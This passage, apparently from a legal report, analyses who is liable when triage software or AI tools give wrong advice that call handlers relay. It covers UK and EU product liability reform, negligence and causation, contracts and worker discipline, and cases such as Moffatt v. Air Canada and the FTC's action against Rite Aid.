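The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose". Its consultation page, *Product liability*, provisionally proposes defining "product" to include software and AI systems, whether the buyer gets them on a disk or as a download. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a new law, so patients are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

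The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), covers software, including AI, and leaves contract and fault-based claims available. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so tools already on sale generally stay under the old law. A later update that substantially changes one of these tools might bring it under the new rules.

Each member state must pass its own law to implement a directive, and many are late. In late summer, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since published its Act, on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a small-business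 blog, that Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. A patient generally cannot rely on a directive when suing a private company, so an Austrian patient may have to use the old national law until parliament acts.

Northern Ireland is a special case because it still follows some EU product law. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), Medical Protection expects the Directive to apply there from 9 December, even if Westminster passes nothing. *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS, says Northern Ireland must implement the Directive by that date. If Medical Protection is right, patients in Northern Ireland will be able to bring a kind of claim against software makers that patients in England cannot.

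### Proving that the tool was defective

Under the 1987 Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Law Commission says it is unclear what courts should consider when applying this test. The few reported cases suggest that patients may struggle to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused their injury.

One wrong recommendation from a triage tool proves very little. Even perfect triage would have reassured some of the COVID-19 callers who later died, and the maker could point out that clinicians also miss emergencies.

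The patient therefore has to find a fault in the design. With a fixed-rule tool, he can point to a particular rule, such as NHS Pathways' old ranking of anaphylaxis. With a trained model, he might have to show that it failed a group of patients, such as people whose strokes begin with dizziness, unacceptably often. The best evidence of that is probably the maker's test results.

Under the Directive, courts must be able to order the maker to disclose evidence to the patient in a form that people can understand. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that his claim is probable.

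Under Germany's new Act, if the maker ignores a disclosure order, the court presumes that its product was defective. The Act also lets courts order disclosure from bodies that are not being sued, including software and service providers. In a case about a relayed recommendation, these could include a call centre, whose recordings might show whether the handler entered the caller's answers correctly.

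Companies worry that these presumptions will make claims too easy to win. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. States may also apply the presumptions differently, since the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the difficulty required to trigger them in less demanding terms.

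A maker can still avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Germany and Britain allow this defence, but Finland does not. The defence would be weak in the stroke case, because testing the model on more callers with dizziness would have revealed the problem.

Time limits are another obstacle in Britain, where a claim under the Act generally expires ten years after the producer supplied the product. NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm. Harm from bad triage usually appears quickly, but the tool can be old. NHS Pathways dates from 2005 and changes about every 12 weeks, so a court might have to decide whether the ten years run from the original release or the latest update. The Law Commission proposes to restart the ten-year period when a producer substantially modifies a product, and to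 allow 25 years for harm that stays hidden.

### Suing the maker for negligence

A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether software is a product. The maker's duty of care comes from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the final consumer if nobody has a reasonable chance to inspect the goods before they reach her. The bottle was opaque, so the café owner could not have seen a snail inside. A health advisor is in much the same position as the café owner, because she passes on a recommendation she cannot check.

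The patient still has to prove that the maker was careless and work out which company to sue. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, expects AI to make identifying the right company harder. The split between Elsevier and NHS 24 in Scotland already makes this hard with a fixed-rule tool. With AI, a company that built a triage tool on another company's general-purpose model is probably easier to sue than the model's developer, because it chose the medical purpose and should have tested for it.

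Makers now find it harder to argue that their responsibility ended at the sale. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a report on the German technology site ifun.de, notes that the new German law takes into account a maker's ability to correct its product through updates. The same reasoning could support a negligence claim in England against a maker that learned its tool was missing strokes and did not update it.

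### "The tool only advises"

A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation, so that the law treats that act, and not the defendant's mistake, as the cause of the harm. The act must be out of the ordinary, such as a reckless or wholly unforeseeable one. Michael Darnley's decision to leave the hospital did not break the chain, because it was foreseeable.

The maker's argument is strongest when the person who acted on the advice was able to judge it. In one of Medical Protection's invented cases, an AI tool misses a cancer on a chest X-ray, and a consultant radiologist, reassured by the result, looks at the X-ray and misses it too. Medical Protection thinks that he and the maker should both be liable. That seems right, because the maker sold the tool to influence people like him. But he had the training and authority to disagree, so a court could reasonably assign him a large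 share of the liability.

A health advisor has none of those things, and the maker of NHS Pathways knows this because it writes her training materials and the licence. When she reads out the disposition, she is completing a process the maker designed, so it is hard to call her an independent decision-maker who interrupted it.

In a product liability claim, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers how the maker marketed it and what people might reasonably be expected to do with it. A tool for non-clinical staff therefore has to be safe enough for people who can't spot its mistakes, and the maker cannot rely on them having the skill that the tool was meant to replace.

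The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's approach is consistent with this. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a developer could be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that the developer is more likely to be liable the more the system can do without human input. If a person speaks to the caller, a court should look at what she could do. Her presence makes little practical difference if she has no power to change the recommendation, though the maker would object that it means the tool isn't autonomous.

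The maker can more plausibly blame poor supervision. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, foreseeability depends partly on how much supervision people exercised, or should have exercised. If a health advisor misses an obvious sign that she should fetch a clinician, the maker can point to that failure. It probably would not break the chain of causation, though, because a maker should expect such failures from staff without clinical knowledge. More likely, the employer would share the cost.

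The answers in the table apply where a fault in the tool made the recommendation wrong. They are predictions from general principles, since the courts have not yet decided such a case.

| What happened after the faulty recommendation | Does it break the chain? |
|---|---|
| A health advisor relayed it as her training required | No |
| A health advisor relayed it despite a sign that should have sent her to a clinician | Probably not, but her employer may pay a share |
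| A nurse reviewed the case and agreed | Probably not, but her employer may pay a larger share |
| A nurse realised that it was dangerous and passed it on anyway | Probably |
| A clinic had given receptionists a tool sold only for clinicians | Possibly, unless the maker knew that clinics did this |

Even if several parties are liable for the same injury, the patient does not necessarily have to sue all of them. In England, each generally owes the patient the full amount, and they can then argue among themselves about shares. The EU Directive likewise does not let a maker reduce what it owes the patient just because someone else's act also contributed to the injury.

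American courts developed a similar defence for drug companies, called the learned intermediary rule. A company that properly warns the prescribing doctor generally does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risk for that person. A clerk who reads from a screen is not a learned intermediary, so a toolmaker should find it hard to rely on this rule unless a clinician has reviewed the case.

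### What California bars and what it nearly barred

In England, the Law Commission has noted that defendants might also argue that an AI output nobody predicted broke the chain of causation, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

California law bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So neither a clinic nor the developer of its triage model can avoid a claim by saying that the model acted by itself. But the rule does not stop a developer from admitting that the model was wrong and arguing that a nurse should have caught the mistake.

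AB 2575 would have limited that argument too. The California bill's June text applied to anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system. If the system harmed a patient, none of them could have argued that a health worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause, the American term for a later event that ends a defendant's liability. The clause covered failures by a licensed professional "or other health care worker". Unlike the bill's protection against retaliation, it did not depend on the worker's scope of practice, so it could have applied to a clinic's clerk. But the bill did not define "other health care worker", and its definition of the software probably left out fixed-rule scripts.

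Makers would have kept most of their other arguments, such as disputing causation and foreseeability or asking a jury to assign part of the fault to the worker or the clinic. Sharing the fault can save a maker a lot of money in California, where each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a patient wins $1 million for financial losses and $1 million for pain and suffering, and the jury finds the maker 70% at fault, the maker may have to pay all of the first sum but only $700,000 of the second.

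According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the clause was still in the final version of 4 September. It failed when Newsom vetoed the bill. His reported objections concerned the protection against retaliation, so the clause may have failed only because it was in the same bill.

The veto leaves makers free to argue that a clerk failed to override a recommendation, but that defence is weak if she had no permission to override it. Once AB 1979 takes effect, a maker would do better to blame the clinic for letting AI direct her. If the maker sold its tool for nurses and made that clear, a clinic that gave it to clerks could well bear most of the liability. A maker that advertised the tool as a way to manage without nurses could hardly claim that it didn't expect clerks to use it.

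### The makers' case

Makers can reasonably object to paying for things they cannot control. They do not decide how many clinicians are on shift, how carefully a handler asks the questions, or whether a practice lets its receptionists use software meant for GPs. Oliver Shelley's callback came 81 minutes late because of a queue, and no change to NHS Pathways would have shortened that queue. Hannah Royle's call handlers had not completed the questions correctly. A company with hundreds of customers cannot listen to their calls, and it may never learn that a customer has changed a setting.

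The cost of insuring against this liability could also keep small companies out of the market or raise the price of their tools. That would be a loss to patients if the tools are better than what services use now.

These are good reasons not to make a maker pay for its customers' mistakes, but they don't justify excusing it for a fault in its own product. Makers also have more control than the argument implies. They choose who the tool is for, how cautious it is and what training users need, and they can set conditions of use, as NHS Pathways' licence does by requiring clinical cover. If the deploying organisation changes the tool, for example by retraining a model on its own calls, it can be responsible under the Directive for any substantial modification. The Law Commission also proposes to clarify who is liable for a product modified after supply.

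### Recovering the money under the contract

Most patients will sue the organisation that advised them, so the maker is likely to pay only if that organisation can recover the money. One way is to seek a contribution from the maker. According to *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), an NHS trust would do this under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a party that has paid for an injury recover a fair share from anyone else liable for it.

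However, the Act applies only if the maker is itself legally liable to the patient. As long as software falls outside the product liability rules in the 1987 Act, the NHS organisation generally has to prove that the maker was negligent, just as the patient would.

A contract can avoid that problem if the maker promises an indemnity, meaning it will cover the organisation's losses if the tool is defective, whether or not anyone was careless. NHS Resolution advises NHS bodies to require makers to hold enough indemnity cover and provide "a clear route of recovery". Bodies that agree to carry the risk themselves may face additional liability. Contracts can also cap what the maker pays, including under the 1978 Act.

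The table shows how much the call centre might recover of the £2 million it paid to the man with the stroke, assuming a court would hold the maker 60% responsible if the maker was negligent.

| Position | Recovered from the maker | Left with the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Maker negligent, no cap in the contract | £1.2 million | £0.8 million |
| Maker negligent, contract caps all its liability at £500,000 | £0.5 million | £1.5 million |
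| Maker not negligent, no indemnity | £0 | £2 million |
| Full indemnity, maker insured | £2 million | £0 |
| Full indemnity, maker insolvent with £1 million of insurance | £1 million | £1 million |

Whether the cost can be passed on can depend more on the wording of the contract than on the quality of the tool. A large hospital trust may be able to negotiate an indemnity, but a GP surgery will often have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Pulse's *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, an article paid for by a medical defence organisation, describes an AI triage system that books a patient who needs urgent care into a routine appointment a week later. It advises practices to make sure their contracts clearly set out the supplier's liabilities.

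The maker can also state in the contract that the tool only advises, and may require a qualified clinician to check every output before anyone acts on it. A surgery that agrees to this and then has receptionists relay outputs without that check is in breach, and may lose the maker's indemnity.

Such terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them. Under the EU Directive, makers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Medical Protection takes this to mean that makers also cannot limit their liability in contracts with health organisations. That reading is probably too broad, because the rule protects the injured person's claim, not a hospital's attempt to recover its costs.

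### Medical Protection's proposals

In a June 2026 report, Medical Protection calls for the UK to adapt the EU Directive and classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. It argues that the change would make doctors more willing to use AI, push developers towards safer designs and divide responsibility more fairly. The NHS and doctors would also pay less when a defective tool causes harm.

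The organisation has an interest in this, since its members are among those who would pay less. But the safety argument doesn't depend on that interest. A maker that has to pay for its tool's faults has a stronger reason to find them, and is usually better placed to do so than the surgery that bought the tool.

The report concentrates on doctors, who fear becoming the "liability sink". A call handler who relays a faulty recommendation is in less danger of that, because her employer normally pays. The change would help her employer most by letting it recover a share of the compensation from the maker under the 1978 Act without proving negligence. However, a law that covered only AI systems would probably leave out NHS Pathways, so a patient harmed by a fixed rule would have a weaker claim than one harmed by a trained model. The Law Commission's proposal avoids this by including all software.

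The Department of Health and Social Care welcomed the report and promised to review its recommendations, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*. This promise does not commit the department to legislation. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers powers over product safety, but Medical Protection points out that the Act does not settle who pays when a product causes harm.

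A 2025 white paper from Medical Protection's charitable foundation, the University of York and others suggests that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information without a recommendation, so that the clinician clearly makes the decision. That could work for a GP, but a call handler who saw only a list of risk factors would have to decide how long the caller could wait.

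## Can the worker be personally blamed or punished?

A health advisor is unlikely to pay compensation for bad advice, because the cost normally falls on her employer or the NHS scheme. She can still lose her job, face public criticism from a coroner or, in an extreme case, stand trial. A nurse who makes the same mistake can also lose her right to practise.

### Retraining, dismissal and debt

Employers can respond to a mistake with retraining, sometimes for staff who had no part in it. In September 2021, after Hannah Royle's death, NHS Digital added material to the core course for health advisors and clinicians, and left providers to give existing staff similar training.

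A Scottish case shows how an employer can move from retraining to dismissal, although the worker was a registered nurse. In December 2013 a 50-year-old man rang NHS 24 with chest pain, jaw pain, breathlessness and tingling arms. The nurse, Patricia Pillar, sent him to an out-of-hours GP centre instead of calling an ambulance, and he had a heart attack. She had made a very similar error in 2010 and a different one in 2012. Each time, NHS 24 had taken her off calls, given her a development plan and let her return. She completed a plan after the 2013 call too, and only then learned that NHS 24 might treat the call as gross misconduct. NHS 24 dismissed her in September 2014.

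An employment tribunal found the dismissal unfair, partly because the investigators had included the earlier incidents, which NHS 24 had never treated as disciplinary matters. It also cut the nurse's compensation by 70% because she had departed from the service's algorithm, the set of questions nurses worked through, without properly recording why. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *NHS 24 v Pillar* (2017) that the dismissal was fair and that the earlier incidents were relevant. So a mistake that led to no disciplinary action at the time can still count against the worker years later.

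Pillar was allowed to use her own judgement as long as she wrote down her reasons. A health advisor on NHS 111 is not allowed to do this, so she avoids some errors of judgement, but any departure from the questions is itself a breach.

An employer that has compensated a patient can, in theory, recover the money from the employee who was careless. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver had reversed into his father at work. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately. A call centre would also gain little by suing a low-paid call handler.

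### Inquests and professional regulators

A coroner can publicly find that an individual's work was poor. *Inquest hears ambulance call-handler made wrong decision*, a news story archived by News Sniffer, describes the inquest into the death of Ann Walters, who had rung 111 because she was breathless. After she said she would rather see a doctor, a triage nurse stood down an ambulance that was a minute from her home. He told the inquest that this was the wrong decision, and the coroner ruled that the handling fell below the ambulance service's standards. The press reported the nurse's name and his admission, even though the coroner thought paramedics were unlikely to have saved her.

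A nurse also answers to the Nursing and Midwifery Council, and a paramedic to the Health and Care Professions Council. Either body can restrict, suspend or end a person's right to practise, whatever the employer decides. A health advisor has no equivalent body. If one call centre dismisses her, another may hire her without any regulator having examined what she did, which leaves callers less protected. She also has no regulator's published standards to cite when a manager asks her to do something unsafe.

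### Prosecution

The most serious charge in England and Wales is gross negligence manslaughter. According to Browne Jacobson's *Corporate and gross negligence manslaughter in the health and social care sector* (2025), a law firm's guide, prosecutors must prove that the individual owed the dead person a duty of care and breached it, that a reasonably prudent person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the breach caused or contributed to the death and was so bad as to be criminal.

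Courts read that last requirement narrowly. Parklane Plowden's *Clarifying a conclusion of unlawful killing* quotes case law that defines an obvious risk as "present, clear, and unambiguous". *Rose v Regina* (2017) concerned an optometrist who examined a boy five months before he died of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Prosecutors said she should have spotted it. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk must be obvious from what was known at the time of the breach, not from what a proper examination would have revealed.

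During a phone call, a health advisor might carelessly skip a question whose answer would have revealed a heart attack. Under that rule, if nothing else on the call pointed to one, she has done her job badly but has not committed manslaughter.

Two foreign prosecutions show when frontline workers risk personal blame or punishment, though neither involved a worker relaying a tool's advice. In late 2017 Naomi Musenga, aged 22, rang the Strasbourg ambulance service with severe stomach pain and said she was going to die. The operator answered, "You'll definitely die one day, like everyone else", according to BBC News' *Outrage over death of young French mother after ambulance call mocked*. Musenga reached hospital through another service and died there. Government inspectors found that the operator had asked her no questions about her condition (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Décès de Naomi Musenga*).

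Medical experts concluded that Musenga was already beyond treatment when she called, so the manslaughter case ended before trial. A Strasbourg court instead convicted the operator of failing to assist a person in danger. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Affaire Musenga* (2024) reports a 12-month suspended sentence, two months more than prosecutors requested, and an order to pay €15,000 towards the family's legal fees. The operator had ten days to appeal.

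English law has no general offence of failing to help a stranger. The nearest equivalent is wilful neglect by a paid care worker, which has been an offence since 2015 and does not require proof that the neglect caused harm. It is unclear whether a call handler "has the care of" a caller, as the offence requires.

In the American case, a dispatcher in Greene County, Pennsylvania, took a call about Diania Kronk in July 2020. Before sending an ambulance, he wanted assurances that she would agree to go to hospital. Her daughter had told him that her mother was turning yellow and might die. No ambulance went, and a relative found Kronk dead the next day. Prosecutors charged the dispatcher with involuntary manslaughter two years later. He had already lost his job when a new district attorney dropped the case in June 2024, relying on a police memo that said the dispatcher might not have been trained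 properly (Scolforo (2024), in *Involuntary manslaughter case dropped against 911 dispatcher in Pennsylvania woman's death*).

Prosecutors had also charged three of his supervisors, over records of the case rather than his training. A judge dismissed those charges for lack of "a scintilla of evidence", TribLive reported. In England, it is also hard to turn poor training into a charge against the organisation. Corporate manslaughter requires senior management's failings to be a substantial part of the breach, so prosecutors have to trace the problem to managers well above the call centre.

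### The Professional Standards Authority's workshop

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. In February 2026 it held a workshop on professionals who use AI, and *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) reported the results that April. The report records the opinions of the 38 people who attended, mostly service users and regulators. Professionals who use AI were absent because they had separate events. The report does not present its findings as recommendations.

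Attendees wanted regulators to clarify who is responsible when AI causes harm, but could not agree on a general rule. Smith and colleagues conclude that regulators probably cannot settle this until there is legislation or case law. They suggest that regulators could instead list what a careful professional does: check that the tool is approved for the purpose, follow the guidance on using it, ask whether the output looks plausible, and report errors. If professionals had to report errors, their employers would have to provide a way to do so.

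The report's main warning is that a "perfect storm" of three conditions could leave a professional taking the blame for a system. The table compares a doctor using an AI tool with a health advisor using NHS Pathways, which has fixed rules.

| Condition | Doctor | Health advisor |
|---|---|---|
| The employer requires or encourages use of the tool | Often encourages it | Requires it on every call |
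| The user has too little power to challenge the tool | Can reject the output, if there is time to check it | Cannot change the disposition, only ask for a clinician |
| The user keeps all personal responsibility as the decision-maker | Largely, because the final decision is the doctor's | No, because the decision was never hers |

The health advisor is worse off than the doctor on the first two conditions and much better off on the last. An employer would bring all the conditions together if it began describing her as the human who makes the final decision without giving her the training or authority to make one. A buyer of an AI triage tool might be tempted to do that because human review makes such tools acceptable to many people.

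Smith and colleagues note that some people who use AI in health care have no statutory regulator and belong to no accredited register. For them, the employer's requirements matter more. One attendee proposed that people should not use AI until they are experts, because "you need to be better than the AI" to know when it is wrong. This rule would bar every health advisor from relaying AI advice unless a clinician had checked it.

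Attendees discussed an invented case in which a student nurse used a monitor set for adults on a four-year-old, so it did not flag the child's slow heart rate, but staff noticed in time. One attendee was content to treat this as a chance to learn, without assigning fault, because no harm was done, but thought that harm might change the answer, as many people would. The student's mistake would have been the same either way. A health advisor rarely learns what happens to her callers, so judging her by the outcome means judging her by something she could not see or influence after she hung up.

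### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame for something only if they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. A health advisor meets each condition in some parts of the call but not in others.

The call handler does not know whether the disposition is medically right. Her initial training lasts about ten weeks and teaches her to use the questions, not to diagnose. Clinicians, who already have a professional qualification, get about 14 weeks, NHS England told Byline Times (*Outside the system*, 2023). But the handler knows what the caller said, how he sounded and which situations she was trained to pass on. She needs no medical knowledge to notice that the patient cannot speak, as on the first Hannah Royle call.

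Her control is also partial. She controls how she asks a question, what she enters and whether she asks for help, but she cannot rewrite a question, change a disposition or shorten the queue for a clinician. If there is nobody to ask for help, she loses her most important means of control, and the blame for what follows should shift to whoever decided the staffing levels.

Someone who doesn't know a fact because she never bothered to ask may deserve blame for not asking. Morality and discipline go further here than the criminal law does after *Rose*, because an employer can fairly punish a handler for skipping the question even if she had no idea what the answer would have been.

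### Crumple zones and sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which she had little control. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps because they thought the system had too much water. It had too little, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level, and managers had spent weeks putting off a shutdown needed to deal with a clogged filter. The newspapers blamed human error. In the Therac-25 accidents of the 1980s, by contrast, a software fault caused a radiotherapy machine to give massive overdoses, and the maker was blamed. The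 technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients felt pain, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story broke.

The comparison suggests that people are unlikely to blame a call handler for relaying a plausible error once they understand the tool, because she is in the same position as the Therac-25 technicians. It also suggests that she is more exposed to blame when the call contained a warning that she half noticed and could not act on. The risk is greater if a recording reaches the public before an investigation ends, because people will hear her voice but not the meeting where the tool's designers chose the order of the questions.

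A toolmaker's explanation can also shift blame toward the worker, even when offered in good faith. NHS England said of Oliver Shelley's call that choosing other symptoms would have led to an ambulance. This was accurate and useful, but it attributed the failure to the call handler's choice rather than to a design that depends on an untrained person choosing well.

English coroners have mostly resisted blaming the worker. Christine Clegg, 79, died after a fall in a Hull care home in June 2025. A care worker had told NHS 111 that Clegg "put herself on the floor" and had a bump on the head, so the operator followed a script for minor wounds. The coroner asked for the script to change, according to NR Times' *NHS 111 script "must exclude head injuries" after care home death* (2026). This is only weak evidence of how services treat their staff, because coroners' reports of this kind are addressed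 to organisations that could prevent future deaths and would not mention an operator's disciplinary hearing.

Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to the law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A heat sink draws heat away from a machine, and they fear that a clinician will draw liability away from everyone who designed, bought and approved an AI tool. Patients will usually find it easier to prove that a doctor was careless than that software was defective, and even when her employer pays the damages, it does so because a court has found her at fault.

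This fits a health advisor less well than a doctor, because a court expects less of her. But she may still blame herself, even if her employer can truthfully tell her that she is not legally to blame. Lawton and colleagues point out that clinicians involved in serious incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that it is harder to recover by learning from a mistake if nobody can explain how the AI made it. Turnbull and colleagues found a sense of responsibility, and sometimes anxiety, among NHS 111 call handlers too, even though their tool's rules can be traced.

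### The case for holding workers to account

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society for what they do. Blaming only "the system" would clear the Strasbourg operator of any wrongdoing. She blamed pressure of work, with some justification. Emergency calls had trebled nationally since 1988, according to BBC News' *Naomi Musenga death*, and she was four hours into her first shift after two weeks' leave. Inspectors also found failings across the ambulance service, whose head resigned, although the health minister ruled out further sanctions on the hospital (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Affaire Naomi Musenga*). None of this explains mocking a frightened woman or asking her no questions. The service's failings are a reason to punish others as well, but they do not excuse her.

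Accountability may also keep staff alert. Some participants at the PSA workshop feared that a no-fault culture would encourage people to accept AI passively. A handler who will never have to explain how they handled a call has less reason to spend ten minutes waiting for a nurse, and people already tend to accept what is on the screen (automation bias). Nobody has tested whether a no-fault culture has this effect on triage lines.

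The effect of punishment depends on what it is for. An employer that wants handlers to escalate has to treat failing to ask for help as more serious than asking unnecessarily. Punishing handlers for bad outcomes would do less good and give them a reason to hide mistakes.

### Three calls

A woman rings a health advisor about an aching calf. The advisor asks every question as written, enters the answers correctly and relays the software's recommendation to see a GP within three days. The pain comes from a blood clot, and the woman dies that night. The advisor deserves no blame because she had no reason to doubt the advice, whether fixed rules or a trained model produced it.

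Suppose, though, that the caller mentioned a long flight, and the advisor's mother had once had a clot after flying. The employer could not discipline the advisor for failing to use knowledge the job doesn't require. But she had a reason to ask a nurse and didn't mention it, and she might fairly feel that she should have.

A father tells an advisor that his son has a fever and "won't put his chin down". The advisor enters "no" for the on-screen question about a stiff neck. If she misheard him over a crying child, she made the kind of slip that everyone makes eventually. It may be negligent in law, and her employer should coach her and check the wording of the question. If she heard him but knowingly entered the wrong answer because she was tired of sending ambulances to children with colds, she made a clinical decision that she had neither the training nor the permission to make. That could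 justify dismissal, even though she may have meant to save an ambulance for somebody sicker.

One recording may not show which of these happened. An auditor could look at more of her calls, because mishearing should produce errors in both directions, while a handler who steers the tool will mostly err towards sending fewer ambulances.

**An obvious emergency.** A man rings about a cough, and the tool recommends a pharmacist. While the advisor is telling him this, he says that he can't breathe, and then she hears only gasping. She finishes the sentence, wishes him well and takes the next call. The recommendation was reasonable when it appeared, but a layperson would have understood that it no longer applied. She could have gone back to the emergency questions or shouted for a clinician. If she had a target for call length, her managers might deserve blame too, but the target would not excuse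 her.

If the man died, prosecutors could argue that the risk of death was obvious from what she heard, without relying on anything further questions would have revealed. They would still have to prove that hanging up contributed to his death. If experts thought that no ambulance could have reached him in time, a manslaughter charge would fail, but her employer could still dismiss her over the call.

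## Do the same rules apply to customers outside healthcare?

Shops, airlines, banks and benefits offices also have staff who tell people what a computer has decided. If the computer is wrong, the customer usually loses money, access to a service or some dignity, and is seldom injured.

Courts are slower to award damages for careless words that cause only financial loss than for those that cause physical injury, as in Michael Darnley's claim. Customers who lose only money generally have to show that the speaker took on responsibility for the information and that they reasonably relied on it. Otherwise, they need a contract, a consumer law or a regulator to help them.

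Workers outside healthcare may also need a different kind of help. A health advisor cannot tell whether a disposition is medically right, so she needs someone with more knowledge. A clerk in a benefits office may know that the figure on her screen is wrong but need someone with the authority to change it.

### An airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price return flights from Vancouver to Toronto, applied for a partial refund, and learned from staff that the airline did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct rule.

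In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

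The damages in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* are probably C$10 too low. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the decision uses C$1,630.36. In an email to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada lost partly because it filed little evidence. It did not supply the contract terms it relied on. It also did not explain what kind of chatbot it had, so the case does not show whether the wrong answer came from fixed rules or a trained model.

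If a phone agent had instead looked up the chatbot's answer and read it to Moffatt, the airline's defence would have been even weaker, because employers have long been responsible for what their staff tell customers. Moffatt would also not have had to prove that the agent was careless, because the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care over its statements. A company that gives its staff a wrong answer to read out has probably not taken that care.

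A claim that a company misstated its own policy is easier to prove than a claim over wrong triage advice. An airline knows its refund policy, so if it misstates the policy, somebody was almost certainly careless, whereas a triage tool can miss a stroke without anyone being careless.

Moffatt also spoke to an Air Canada agent by phone on the day of the first booking. The agent quoted a reduced fare of about C$380 each way, which the tribunal used to calculate the damages because the airline offered no other figure. There was no evidence that the agent discussed claiming the reduced fare after travel. If the agent had explained the real rule before Moffatt booked, the claim would probably have failed, since Moffatt could hardly have kept relying on the chatbot. Staff who know the policy can therefore prevent both the customer's mistake and the resulting claim, as long as they are allowed to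 contradict the AI.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Proving what was said on a phone call would have been harder. The airline might have kept a recording, but the customer would have had to get hold of it.

British consumers may not need to prove carelessness. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader or its staff tell a consumer about a service can become a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. A wrong statement is then a breach of contract, whether a person or an AI system produced it.

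### Shop staff and false matches

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition software in some of its shops. The software compared customers' faces with images of people the company had linked to shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and alerted staff when it found a match. Unlike NHS Pathways, this kind of software learns from data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of acting on thousands of false matches. According to its complaint, quoted in Retail Dive, employees "followed consumers around its stores, searched them, ordered them to leave". They also called the police and publicly accused people of theft, sometimes in front of friends or family.

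Unlike a health advisor, a shop worker could check a facial recognition match by comparing the picture with the person in front of her. Some of the false matches should have been obvious. But the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not kept poor-quality images out of the system, trained staff to expect false matches or tracked how often they happened. Company policy required staff to report a "bad match" in a later version of the software, but the company did not make sure that they did.

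Rite Aid also told employees not to reveal its facial recognition technology to customers or the media, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a law firm's account of the complaint. Shoppers therefore had no reason to ask for a second look at a match, and employees had to present the software's matches as their own suspicions. The technology was also more likely to produce false matches in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian.

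The FTC (2023) settled the case with an order that bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's practices were unfair, which in American law means that they were likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Individual shoppers did not have to prove how they had been harmed. The FTC brought the case against the company, not the staff who had made the accusations.

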